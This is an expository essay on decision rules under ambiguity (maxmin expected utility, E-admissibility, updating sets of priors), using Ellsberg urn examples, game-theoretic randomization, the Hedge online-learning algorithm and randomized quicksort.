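The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld compared the maxmin rule with E-admissibility in a 2004 article and argued for E-admissibility. The two rules relax different parts of expected utility theory. Maxmin expected utility gives each option a number, so it ranks all options regardless of what else is on the menu, but it violates the independence axiom. E-admissibility provides no such ranking, because it accepts h when f is the only alternative but rejects h when g is also available. It does keep a form of independence: if neither of two options is acceptable, no mixture of them is either. Under any prior, something else on the menu has higher expected utility than both options, and therefore higher than any mixture of them.

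Agents who follow the maxmin rule violate this principle in the three-bet example. They prefer h to both f and g, but they prefer a coin toss between f and g to all three.

A maxmin chooser won't be troubled by this, because they gave up independence in order to hedge. Seidenfeld therefore relied on sequences of decisions, in which a chooser who violates independence may, for example, pay to avoid free information. Checking for sure losses is a simpler test, but it doesn't separate the rules. Schervish and colleagues call a bet favourable if it is the only acceptable option when the alternative is not betting, and show that under all three rules no finite collection of favourable bets can produce a sure loss. If the bets together lost in every state, their total expected utility would be negative under any prior, so at least one bet would have negative expected utility under that prior and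 could not be favourable.

### A rule that advises against its own use

Pettigrew and colleagues raise a related objection that doesn't involve a sequence of choices. They ask which rule an agent should want to use before she knows which decision she will face. A *picking strategy* specifies what to choose in each decision she might face. A rule *undermines itself* if using it to choose among picking strategies means rejecting the one that always picks what the rule recommends.

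The three bets are enough to show the problem. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent will choose between f and h or between g and h. A maxmin chooser takes h in either case. The table shows what several strategies are worth before the coin lands.

| Strategy | Value if p is 0.25 | Value if p is 0.75 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take h in either case | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Take the bet in either case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
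| Take f if offered, otherwise h | 0.325 | 0.575 | 0.325 |
| Take g if offered, otherwise h | 0.575 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Toss a second coin between the bet and h | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Under the maxmin rule, the agent should plan to take the bet in either case, and would therefore rather hand the decision to someone who ignores the rule than to someone who follows it.

Pettigrew and colleagues use an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent is equally likely to face either of these decisions:

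- £10 if the ball is red, or £11 if it is black and £1 otherwise
- £10 if the ball is black or yellow, or £11 if it is red or yellow and £1 otherwise

Someone who follows maxmin expected utility picks the £10 bet each time and averages £5 whatever the colour of the ball. The opposite choices would average £6.

They regard this as a reason to reject the rule, because if it were the correct theory of rational choice, it would be irrational to choose as it recommends. Ulysses had a good reason to have himself tied to the mast, because he expected the Sirens to distort his judgement. But here the agent's values stay the same, and learning which decision has come up gives no information about H. Expected utility avoids this problem when the decision that comes up is independent of the state, because a strategy that picks the best option under p in every decision is also the best strategy under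 p.

### Replies for the maxmin rule

Pettigrew and colleagues give a more general result in answer to the objection that the two decisions and their odds were chosen to expose a conflict. Suppose the agent has precise probabilities for which decision will come up, and ties in expected utility have probability zero. A strategy is then acceptable under the maxmin rule only if almost all of its choices fit a single prior. But the prior that explains a maxmin choice often changes from one decision to the next. If the probabilities are also spread smoothly over the possible decisions, and no single prior fits the rule's choices across them, then at least some strategies that follow the rule in each decision are unacceptable under the rule itself. The problem is therefore common, but it still depends on precise probabilities for the decisions, which someone who accepts ambiguity about H might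 not have.

Another reply restricts the rule to ordinary decisions and excludes choosing a strategy. Pettigrew and colleagues point out that choosing a strategy has the same structure as an ordinary decision. The table above could also describe five tickets whose payoffs depend on a coin and on H, and a theory of rational choice should cover the choice between those tickets.

A maxmin chooser can instead apply the rule to each decision separately and average the results, as with a coin tossed before the draw. Taking h in either case is then worth 0.4 and taking the bet is worth 0.25, so the plan the rule ranks best in advance is also the one it recommends at each decision. But the agent then prefers an expected 0.4 to an expected 0.5 in both states, and consistency does not seem to justify this preference. It is more plausible that the best strategy is a hedge, which the agent can obtain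 only by sticking to a plan after learning which decision has come up.

The best positive argument for the maxmin rule starts from the fact that people have to choose even when their priors disagree. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, connect two rankings of acts. The first ranks an act above another only if every prior agrees, so it leaves many pairs unranked, while the second is complete. The *consistency* condition requires the complete ranking to follow the priors when they are unanimous, and *caution* requires it to favour a sure payoff over an uncertain act unless the act is at least as good under every prior. As *Objective rationality* (2016) explains, these two conditions imply uncertainty aversion, and the complete ranking must then be maxmin expected utility with the same set of priors.

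Bet f is worth at least 0.25 under every prior, so consistency makes it worth at least 0.25 to the agent. For any sure payoff above 0.25, f is worth less than that payoff under some prior, so caution favours the payoff. Bet f must therefore be worth exactly 0.25. The even mixture is worth 0.5 under every prior, so consistency alone fixes its value. A critic of this conclusion has to reject caution. Caution gives the agent an answer when a bet is better than a sure payoff under some priors and worse under others, but it isn't obvious that reason requires the agent to favour the sure payoff in every such case.

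E-admissibility often permits more than one option. In the three-bet example with a coin, it permits f, g and every mixture of the two, but gives no way to choose among them. For this reason, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* notes that anyone who wants a single figure for what new information is worth needs a further rule for selecting among the permitted options. Troffaes sees this as an advantage, because the permitted set shrinks as the agent's beliefs become more definite, whereas the maxmin rule usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance. If the agent in the example knew nothing about p, the maxmin rule would still select h alone from f, g and h. If the agent then learned that p lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the rule would reject h and permit either f or g, each with a minimum expected value of 0.45.

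An agent can't safely pick just any permitted option in each decision. E-admissibility permits either option in a choice between f and h, and either option in a choice between g and h. But taking h in both cases is not an E-admissible strategy, because h is best against f only if p is at most 0.4 and best against g only if p is at least 0.6. Tossing a coin in both cases fails too, because it is optimal only if p is 0.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Pettigrew and colleagues show that, if the decision that comes up is independent of H under every prior, E-admissibility permits only strategies whose choices almost surely fit a single prior. Such strategies exist and are consistent with the rule, so the rule doesn't undermine itself. But an agent who follows one of them behaves like an expected-utility maximizer who has settled on one prior from the set, and it is unclear how much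 of the original ambiguity remains.

Levi filled the gap by adding a second test. In Seamus Bradley's description, the agent first discards options that aren't E-admissible, then chooses the remaining one with the best worst-case expected utility. With a coin available, this rule also requires the even mixture of f and g, so Levi's full theory agrees with the maxmin rule in the example. Without a coin, an agent offered f and h takes h, since both are E-admissible and h has the better worst case. Oddly, if g is then added to the menu, h is no longer E-admissible, and the agent may take f, which was unacceptable when g was unavailable. Bradley found some flaw of this sort in every rule more selective than maximality, and concluded that maximality at least identifies options that nobody should choose.

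## An announcement about the urn: how worst-case choosers come to abandon their plans

A maxmin chooser can drop a plan after seeing how a coin landed, even though the coin carries no information about the urn. News about the ball can have the same effect, even on a plan that never involved a coin. Economists usually illustrate this with the other urn from Ellsberg's 1961 article, the one Pettigrew and colleagues borrowed. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

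People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but they also prefer a bet that wins on black or yellow to one that wins on red or yellow. Both times they choose the bet whose probability of winning they know, which is one third in the first pair and two thirds in the second. As with the two urns, no single prior fits both choices, but a maxmin chooser makes both choices if they think the probability of black, b, could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

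Suppose someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 for being right. If it is yellow, the agent makes no bet and receives an amount known in advance, which is 1 in one version of the problem and 0 in the other.

When yellow pays 1, planning to bet on black gives an expected payoff of b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3, whatever the urn contains. Betting on red gives 1 − b, which could be as low as 1/3, so giving red any probability lowers the guaranteed expected payoff. The best plan is therefore to bet on black with certainty. When yellow pays 0, red guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees nothing, so the best plan is to bet on red with certainty.

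After hearing "not yellow", the agent applies *prior-by-prior updating*, which means conditioning every prior in the set by Bayes' rule. The announcement had a probability of 1/3 + b, so the updated probability of red is

r = (1/3) / (1/3 + b).

The value of r is 1 if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 if it has 60. A coin that selects red with probability λ now has an expected payoff of λr + (1 − λ)(1 − r), which is λ when r is 1 and 2/3 − λ/3 when r is 1/3. The lower of the two is highest at λ = 1/2, where both equal 1/2. So the agent tosses a fair coin in both versions.

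| Choice after "not yellow" | Worst case from the start, yellow pays 1 | Worst case from the start, yellow pays 0 | Worst case after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Tossing the coin lowers the guarantee, as calculated at the start, from 2/3 to 1/2 in the first version and from 1/3 to 1/6 in the second. The agent can work this out before anyone draws a ball.

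The agent's plan changes because updating ignores how unlikely the announcement was. If the urn has no black balls, a bet on black cannot win, but the agent would hear "not yellow" only a third of the time. When yellow pays 1, the agent is sure to win the other two thirds of the time, which offsets the bad bet. Conditioning rescales each prior so that its remaining probabilities add to 1, which removes both the payoff on yellow and the low probability of the announcement.

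An agent without a coin would bet on red after "not yellow" in both versions. That would keep to the plan when yellow pays 0, but would reduce the guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3 when yellow pays 1. Being able to toss a coin halves this loss, but creates a loss when yellow pays 0.

### Known losses and unwanted information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein built a general case against ambiguity aversion on examples of this kind in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), published in 2009 as *The ambiguity aversion literature*. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after hearing an analysis that adds no new facts. They argue that Ellsberg's choices may pass this test for a single bet but fail it once the person sees what the same preferences lead to over time.

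In one of their examples, the agent doesn't foresee the change of plan. The agent can take a free ticket that wins on red or yellow, or pay a small fee to choose between red and black after the announcement, with yellow still paying 1. The ticket is worth 1/3 and the plan to bet on black is worth 2/3, so the agent pays the fee. After hearing "not yellow", an agent without a coin bets on red. Whichever ball comes up, this agent gets what the free ticket would have paid, minus the fee.

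Tossing a coin doesn't prevent this. Suppose the free ticket wins on yellow and otherwise uses a fair coin to choose between red and black. The agent still pays the fee in order to bet on black, because that plan guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning and the free ticket guarantees only 1/2. After hearing "not yellow", the agent tosses a coin instead of betting on black, and so has paid for a coin toss that the free ticket already included.

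An agent who foresees the change avoids this loss but would rather not hear the announcement. A bet placed before the announcement guarantees 2/3 in the first version and 1/3 in the second, while an agent who waits will choose the coin, which guarantees only 1/2 and 1/6 respectively. In both versions the agent would give up as much as 1/6 to stay ignorant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange because people are usually averse to ambiguity because they lack good information.

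In the urn example, only one of the two announcements makes the chooser change plans. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example in which every possible observation does. An agent must predict whether a quantity Y is 0 or 1, knowing that it is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, the agent sees another quantity, X, which may be related to Y in any way. The best plan is to ignore X and predict 1, which is right two thirds of the time. But once the agent has seen X, whatever its value, the updated probability that Y is 1 may be anything from 0 to 1, so the agent tosses a fair coin.

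Statisticians call this widening of the range *dilation*. It reasonably describes what the agent knows, because if X and Y could be related in any way, a particular value of X could indicate anything about Y. But an agent who also follows the maxmin rule is sure to replace a prediction that is right two thirds of the time with one that is right half the time, and would again pay up to 1/6 not to look.

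Seidenfeld's 2004 argument against the maxmin rule used sequences with this structure. An expected-utility maximizer never pays to avoid making an observation, because choosing the best response to each possible observation does at least as well on average as choosing without it.

### Is the agent avoiding information or buying commitment?

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these examples don't reveal a dislike of information. Betting before the announcement leaves the agent less informed, but it also ensures that the agent's original judgement determines the bet. In the urn example, the choice between red and black matters only if the ball isn't yellow, so the announcement has no value even to someone who can commit to a plan. The agent who pays to bet early is therefore paying only for commitment.

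To separate the two effects, he changes the bets so that the announcement is useful. One bet now wins on red or yellow, and the other wins only on black. Someone who can commit would take the black bet after "not yellow" and the other bet after "yellow", and so win on black or yellow, with a known chance of 2/3. Without the announcement or a coin, the best available bet guarantees a 1/3 chance. An agent who hears the announcement but can't commit will take the first bet either way, which also guarantees only 1/3. Allowing a coin raises both guarantees to 1/2. In this example, the gain from the information exactly offsets the loss from being unable to commit. Siniscalchi has another example in which some of the gain remains.

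More generally, he argues that a theory can have any two of these features, but not all three: room for every attitude to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and consequentialism, under which a choice depends only on what can still happen. The foresighted agent gives up dynamic consistency and plans around its expected changes of mind, as a smoker might throw away the cigarettes to avoid smoking them later.

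Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the comparison with smoking and rejected it. They say that a craving has a physical source that the smoker can't reason away, whereas a decision rule is a tool the agent can replace. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should study only the preferences that people keep after reflection, and that anyone who still objects to those preferences is expressing a personal taste. This is a good defence of someone who has thought about the pattern and is content with it. But it gives no reason to adopt the maxmin rule to someone who is still deciding, and who may wonder why they need protection from a later choice made with the same aims and one more relevant fact.

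Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, accepts more of the critique. He considers ambiguity aversion only a "semi-rational" response and thinks a rational agent should look for choices that are robust to its uncertainty about the right prior. He notes that one could also turn the critique around and say that, if ambiguity aversion is rational, the difficulties over time are real and people may have to get used to them.

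Nehring starts from an incomplete ranking like the one Gilboa and colleagues used, which places one act above another only if it is better under every prior. Such a ranking stays consistent under prior-by-prior updating, because an act's initial expected utility under each prior is an average of its expected utilities after each possible announcement. If one act is better under a given prior after every announcement, it was also better under that prior before the announcement. But the agent still has to choose when one act is better under some priors and worse under others.

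He uses a version of Pascal's wager to show how a random choice can help with this. Blaise can lead a secular life or follow one of m faiths, each with its own jealous god. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 otherwise. Following a faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if a different god does and −1 if none does. Any one faith is better than a secular life if its god has a probability above 5%. Blaise, who has no evidence for one god over another, is drawn to all of the faiths and considers picking one at random. A random pick is worth −11 + 20/m if a god exists and −1 if none does. With more than 20 faiths, −11 + 20/m is below −10, so a secular life is better than a random pick in every state.

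Blaise concludes that he had no good reason to follow any particular faith, since he could not give each of more than 20 gods a probability above 5%. He uses the random choice to test his reasons and never carries it out. The test also makes the answer depend on the menu, because it has less force if only one faith is available. Nehring accepts this dependence as part of choosing robustly, so his theory, like E-admissibility, gives up a consistent ranking of acts.

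### Opponents who move before or after the announcement

The value of a coin toss depended on whether an imagined opponent moved before or after it. Grünwald and Halpern also use the timing of an opponent's move to explain the change of plan. Their opponent is a bookie whose gain is the agent's loss. In one game, the bookie picks a prior from the set before the agent observes anything. In the other, the bookie picks after both have seen the observation, and can choose any prior in the set that allows it.

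In the first game, the bookie fills the urn before the draw. When yellow pays 1, an agent who plans to bet on black has an expected payoff of 2/3 however many black balls the bookie put in. The agent has no reason to reconsider after hearing "not yellow", because the bookie has already moved. In the second game, the bookie decides how many of the 60 balls are black only after hearing "not yellow". The bookie would choose none if the agent bet on black and all 60 if the agent bet on red, so the agent should toss a fair coin to choose between them.

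Grünwald and Halpern prove that the best plan at the start is an equilibrium strategy in the first game, and that the best choice after updating is an equilibrium strategy in the second. Each is right for its own game before and after the observation. On this account, an agent is inconsistent only if it plans for the first bookie and then plays against the second. Information can hurt the agent in the second game because the bookie also receives it and may use it better.

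Nobody can refill Ellsberg's urn after the announcement, so the first game describes it better. Grünwald and Halpern point out that most agents face no bookie and know only that the right prior is somewhere in the set. Still, their games show that prior-by-prior updating protects against an opponent who can react to the news. Such opponents may also explain why people find ambiguity aversion natural. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people acquire the habit in dealings such as buying a used car, where the other side may know more or be able to change the odds, and misapply it to laboratory urns.

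### Rectangular sets of priors

An agent can avoid the conflict by starting from a different set of priors. A set is *rectangular* if it contains every combination of its beliefs about the first stage with its beliefs about later stages. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, proved that an agent who follows maxmin expected utility at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. (They assume that every prior gives every possible event a positive probability.) With a rectangular set C, the worst case of an act f can be found one stage at a time:

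min over p in C of E_p[f] = min over m of Σ m(x) × (min over p in C of E_p[f | x]),

where x is the announcement and m ranges over the set's beliefs about which announcement will come. The inner minima are the values the agent will use later, so an act that is better after every announcement cannot be worse at the start.

The priors for the three-colour urn are not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red after that announcement each range from 1/3 to 1, but their product is always 1/3, the known share of red balls. The smallest rectangular set that contains these priors also allows pairs with other products. Combining the two lowest values gives red a probability of 1/9, as if the urn held 10 red balls, 20 black and 60 yellow. Combining the two highest gives red a probability of 1, as if all 90 balls were red. The agent knows that both compositions are impossible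 because exactly 30 balls are red.

| Choice after "not yellow" | Worst case with the rectangular set, yellow pays 1 | Worst case with the rectangular set, yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The agent now ranks the coin as the best plan in both versions and will carry it out. But the guarantees of 1/2 and 1/6 are the same ones the inconsistent agent ended up with. The agent sticks to its plan only because it no longer recognizes that other plans are better.

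Ellsberg's pattern also disappears, because the bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3 and the bet on black or yellow is worth nothing. Epstein and Schneider found the same reversal with a narrower range. If b lies between 1/6 and 1/2, then under the smallest rectangular set "red or yellow" is worth 1/2 and "black or yellow" is worth 4/9, even though the agent knows that the second bet has a 2/3 chance of winning. They concluded that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

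A set of priors that is rectangular for one announcement may not be rectangular for another. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein note, the original priors are already rectangular if the agent will be told whether the ball is red. So a simple bet on red is worth 1/3 to an agent who expects to hear about red and 1/9 to one who expects to hear about yellow, even if neither will have a decision to make afterwards. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover whatever information people receive, not only the cases where it has no problems.

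Rectangular sets are more natural when the agent's beliefs are about one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that moves up or down by 1 in each period, where the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies in some interval around one half. If the agent knows of no link between the chance in one period and the chance in the next, every combination of chances is possible, so the rectangular set adds none that the agent could rule out. The rectangular set causes difficulty with the urn because the agent does know of such a link.

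Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, defend enlarging the set even then. They extend Gilboa and colleagues' two rankings to decisions over time and assume versions of consistency and caution that apply stage by stage. The resulting agent uses the smallest rectangular set containing the priors that the evidence allows. Their example shows how much of the evidence this agent may disregard. An urn of 100 balls has as many red balls as yellow and as many blue as pink, so exactly 50 are blue or yellow. Someone will announce whether the drawn ball is from the red-blue group or the yellow-pink group. A bet on blue or yellow has an even chance of winning before the announcement, but after either announcement its chance could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent using the rectangular set therefore values the bet at 0 from the start.

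Ceron and Vergopoulos regard this as recognizing an ambiguity that the agent will face after the announcement. However, the agent would then choose a sure 0.01 over a known even chance of winning 1, even with no further choices to make. If consistency is meant to stop the agent from rejecting good bets after hearing news, rejecting them beforehand seems a poor solution.

Requiring consistency also has a drawback for rules other than maxmin. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, study people who plan their consumption over a long period and value each plan by today's consumption and the value of what follows. Under the usual assumptions, such people must stay equally averse to ambiguity however well off they become. Marinacci and colleagues cite experiments by Baillon and Placido that suggest the aversion falls as people become better off.

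### Letting the update depend on the plan

An agent has to give up consequentialism to keep both the known third and the best plans, because the two versions of the problem offer the same choice between the same two bets once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) therefore lets the update depend on the plan and the options as well as on the announcement. The agent still follows the maxmin rule after the announcement, but conditions only some of the original priors on it, selected so that the plan that was best beforehand remains best.

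When yellow pays 1, the plan is to bet on black. After the announcement "not yellow", black is at least as good as any coin toss only if every updated prior gives red a probability of at most 1/2, so the agent keeps only priors under which the urn has at least 30 black balls. When yellow pays 0, the plan is to bet on red, and the agent keeps only priors with at most 30 black balls.

If the only options are betting on red and betting on black, the agent can use a single updated prior in both cases, with red and black equally likely, since either bet is then acceptable. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this no longer works when they add a third option, a sure payoff if the ball isn't yellow. If this payoff is 0.6, it doesn't change the best plan in either version, but the planned bet must now be worth at least 0.6 after the announcement. When yellow pays 1, only priors with at least 45 black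 balls meet this condition, and when yellow pays 0, only priors with at most 20 do, so no prior works in both cases.

In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2008), Hanany and Klibanoff extend the approach to other models of ambiguity aversion. Their main argument, given there, is that an agent who had to choose an update rule in advance would want one of these rules, because no other kind does better by the agent's initial judgement. But as with the resolute chooser who follows a coin, the advantage of adopting the rule in advance isn't in itself a reason to believe, after the announcement, that the urn has at least 45 black balls.

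Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts, whereas this agent discards priors because of what it had planned to do. They add that the rule gives no guidance, since the agent must find the best plan before it can know how to update. An example with larger stakes illustrates the first objection. A correct bet pays 10, yellow pays nothing, and the agent may spend 3 before the draw to make yellow pay 10 as well. Spending the money and planning to bet on black guarantees 20/3 − 3 = 11/3, which is more than the 10/3 from keeping the money and planning to bet on red. If the price were 4, the agent would keep the money. So after "not yellow", an agent who has spent the money will bet on black and one who has spent nothing will bet on red, although the money is already gone and both have the same bets available.

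Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe this as letting a sunk cost affect the choice, which economics students learn not to do. The description is slightly unfair, because the agent would also switch to black if somebody had improved the payoff on yellow for free. The bet depends on the amount that yellow would have paid. Siniscalchi also finds the example unconvincing, and says that such dependence is the whole purpose of the approach. But he shares some of the doubts about the approach, because an agent who receives the same information about the same urn in two different problems may perceive different amounts of ambiguity.

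### Infra-Bayesian updating

A related method keeps all the priors and records what yellow would have paid. AI alignment theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020 as part of *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning for agents that hold sets of probabilities. Each prior becomes a constant paired with weights on the states, and the weights need not add up to 1. An act's value is its weighted payoff plus the constant, for whichever pair makes that total lowest.

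After an announcement, the agent removes the excluded states from each pair without scaling up the weights that remain. It then adds to the constant whatever the excluded states would have contributed. If yellow pays g, an act that pays f(red) and f(black) has the following value after "not yellow":

min over b of [1/3 × f(red) + b × f(black) + (2/3 − b) × g].

When g is 1, this gives 1/3 for red, 2/3 for black and 1/2 for a fair coin. When g is 0, it gives 1/3, 0 and 1/6. These are the same as the original values, so the agent carries out the original plan in both versions. A final step rescales all the pairs together so that sure payoffs of 0 and 1 keep their values, which doesn't affect the ranking. Prior-by-prior updating fails because it rescales each prior separately, which loses the information that "not yellow" was unlikely if the urn had no black balls.

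To update, this agent needs to know only what it would have received in the branches that didn't occur, while Hanany and Klibanoff's agent needs to know which plan was best. But the effect on its choices can be just as odd. For bets that pay between 0 and 1, the minimum is at b = 2/3 when yellow pays 1 and at b = 0 when yellow pays 0. After the same announcement, the agent bets as if the urn had 60 black balls in the first version and none in the second.

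These numbers identify the urn composition against which the whole plan needs protection, and that composition depends on what yellow pays. They are easier to accept when read this way than as estimates of what is in the urn. An agent who wants the guarantee to cover the whole plan has a reason to count the payoff on yellow even after learning that the ball isn't yellow. An agent who cares only about the bet it now faces will toss the coin, because it has no reason to count that payoff.

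## A driver, a patrol officer and a worst-case input: randomizing against an opponent

The bookies who acted before or after the announcement only illustrated two decision rules. Some people do face an opponent who tries to anticipate them, and game theorists have long advised such people to randomize. It is less clear whether this advice suits someone who merely doesn't know the facts. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) begins with a driver approaching a stop sign at an empty junction. Driving on would save time, but a patrol officer may be watching. Could it make sense to decide by coin toss?

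Later in the article, Icard supposes that the driver loses 20 units of utility from a ticket and 1.1 from stopping, and that there is a 10% chance an officer is watching. The expected loss is 2 from driving on, 1.55 from deciding by a fair coin, and 1.1 from stopping, so the driver should stop. If the chance of an officer were below 5.5%, driving on would have the smallest expected loss, and at exactly 5.5% all the options would be equally good. The Bayesian argument against randomizing is that, whatever the driver believes about the officer, either stopping or driving on is at least as good as the coin.

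A worst-case chooser wouldn't toss the coin here either. Stopping costs 1.1 whether or not an officer is watching, so it does no better in the case where driving on brings a ticket. If the chance of an officer is between 2% and 10%, driving on and tossing the coin both do worst at 10%, and at that chance stopping costs less than either. The coin can hedge only if the options do badly in different circumstances, as the two antidotes did.

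### Three kinds of officer

Suppose the driver has two routes home, north and south, each with a stop sign the driver plans to run. The officer can watch only one route. Getting home without a ticket is worth 1 and getting a ticket is worth 0.

| Driver's method | Officer is north | Officer is south | Officer predicts the method but not the coin | Officer also sees the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
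| Go north | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go south | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If an officer picks a route without regard to the driver, the driver can treat the officer's location as a state of nature. Whatever the probability that the officer is on the north route, at least one of the routes is as good for the driver as flipping a coin to choose between them.

An officer who can predict how the driver will decide always catches a driver who simply picks a route, but has to guess how a coin will land. Flipping a fair coin therefore gives the driver a 1/2 chance of avoiding a ticket. A biased coin gives a lower chance, because the officer would watch the likelier route. If the officer also sees the coin land, the driver gets a ticket every time.

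A Bayesian can recommend the coin against the officer who predicts only the method, because the driver's choice now affects the state. The officer goes north if the driver picks north and south if the driver picks south, so the value of the coin is not an average of the values of the two routes. The Bayesian evaluates the coin as a third act with its own consequences and ranks it highest. Icard sets such cases aside because nobody disputes that randomizing can help when the state depends on how the agent chooses.

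### Unpredictable to whom?

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, argues that even then the agent doesn't want the coin for its own sake. He discusses *Death in Damascus*, a puzzle in which an oracle predicts whether a traveller will go to Aleppo or Damascus and sends Death to meet her there. Tossing a coin gives her an even chance of survival if the oracle can't predict the toss. But she would be just as happy to choose Aleppo for certain if the oracle couldn't foresee it, because her own uncertainty is useful only as a way to make the oracle uncertain.

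Zollman shows how the two can differ in a simplified game of poker that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each player puts in $1. The responder's card is face up and shows 0.8. The bettor's card is hidden, and its number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the bettor bets $2, the responder can fold or pay $2 to compare cards.

The bettor should always bet with a higher card, which happens 20% of the time, and bluff often enough that one bet in three is a bluff. The responder, who risks $2 to win $4, then does equally well on average by folding or paying. The bettor could use a random device to bluff with one low card in eight. Bluffing whenever the card is below 0.1 works equally well, because the responder can't tell the difference, and it involves no chance beyond the deal.

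Sometimes a player has no better way to be unpredictable than to randomize. The professional poker player Annie Duke found that whenever she changed her play, her opponent Erik Seidel adapted faster. She switched to a strategy that limited her largest possible loss, and beat him. But randomizing doesn't help a player whose face reveals each bluff, because the opponent knows the result before responding, like the officer who sees the coin.

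Zollman raises the difficulty that troubled Ellsberg and Pratt: people who value the mixture itself are worse off by their own standards once they learn how the coin landed. This can also happen to people who aren't pessimists. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows an agent to give extra weight to the chance of a good outcome. In Zollman's example, one gamble pays 2 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, and a second pays −2 and 10 in the same two states. A risk-loving agent values the gambles at about 1.4 and 1.8 but a nearly even mixture of them at 2.4, so whichever gamble the coin selects, the agent would rather have the mixture back.

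Zollman concludes that flipping a coin is hard to justify. Anyone who prefers the flip for its own sake has to explain this change of attitude, and anyone who uses it to influence others could get the same effect another way. The second point is weaker as practical advice, since a coin is often the easiest way to be unpredictable.

### Ten thousand trips home

The difference between a predictable and an unpredictable driver grows with the number of trips. Suppose the officer knows the driver's rule, and the driver hears each evening which route the officer watched. If the rule is deterministic, the officer can work out the next route from past trips, and the driver gets 10,000 tickets in 10,000 trips. Yet the officer watched one of the routes at most 5,000 times, so a driver who always took that route would have gotten no more than that many tickets.

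In the theory of online learning, *regret* is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed option in hindsight. It is distinct from the regret in Savage's minimax rule and from the emotion. The deterministic driver's regret is therefore at least 5,000. A randomized method called *Hedge* has much lower regret. It gives each option a weight of e^(−ηL), where L is the number of tickets the option would have brought so far and η is a small positive number, and picks an option with probability proportional to its weight.

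To see why this works, follow the total weight, which starts at d, the number of options. On a trip where the driver's chance of a ticket is c, the total is multiplied by at most e^(−ηc + η²/8), a standard inequality for losses between 0 and 1. After T trips, the total is still at least the weight of the best option. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

expected tickets − tickets of the best option ≤ (ln d)/η + ηT/8.

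The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln d / T), where it equals √(T ln d / 2). With two routes and 10,000 trips, this is about 59. The expected regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of trips, so the excess per trip shrinks towards zero. *Best-case lower bounds in online learning* (2021) gives the same order for Hedge. The bound holds even if the officer knows the rule and the result of every earlier toss, but an officer who also sees the toss for the current trip can still issue 10,000 tickets.

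In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes someone who bets on horses after seeing how other people have bet. This person can do almost as well as the best of the other bettors, even if there are a billion of them. If losses per race lie between 0 and 1, the formula gives a regret (extra loss compared with the best bettor) of at most about 322 over 10,000 races, or 0.03 per race.

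A bettor who can divide a stake doesn't need to randomize for this, because splitting the money in proportion to the weights guarantees what the random choice gives on average. The driver can't divide a single trip between routes, so has to randomize.

### Yudkowsky and Steinhardt on noise

Similar guarantees come up in a dispute between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky holds that, in principle, a well-informed deterministic method can always match or beat a randomized one, except against an opponent who can predict it. Steinhardt takes Aaronson's side in *The Power of Noise*. All three accept that randomness can't help once the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, but they disagree about whether a designer should have to supply those probabilities.

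*Quicksort*, a common method for sorting lists, is one of Steinhardt's examples. It picks an item, splits the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after, and repeats this on both parts. If the program always picks the first item, a list of 1,000 items already in order takes 499,500 comparisons, because each step removes only one item. If it picks at random, the expected number is about 11,000 for any list of 1,000 different items.

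Yudkowsky would have the designer work out which lists are likely and design for those. Lists that are already in order are common, and picking the middle item sorts them in about 8,000 comparisons, fewer than picking at random. But other lists make the middle item as bad a choice as the first item was here. Steinhardt replies that people reuse parts of software in situations the designer didn't foresee. If a part works well only for certain distributions of inputs, every program that uses it has to supply inputs from those distributions, and nobody can check this from a single input.

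In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky objects that a random bit is just a bit once the program has drawn it. A zero has the same effect on the computation whether it came from a coin or from the designer, so a good analysis shouldn't depend on the source. Similarly, once the bettor's coin has landed heads, the bettor is left with an ordinary bet on red.

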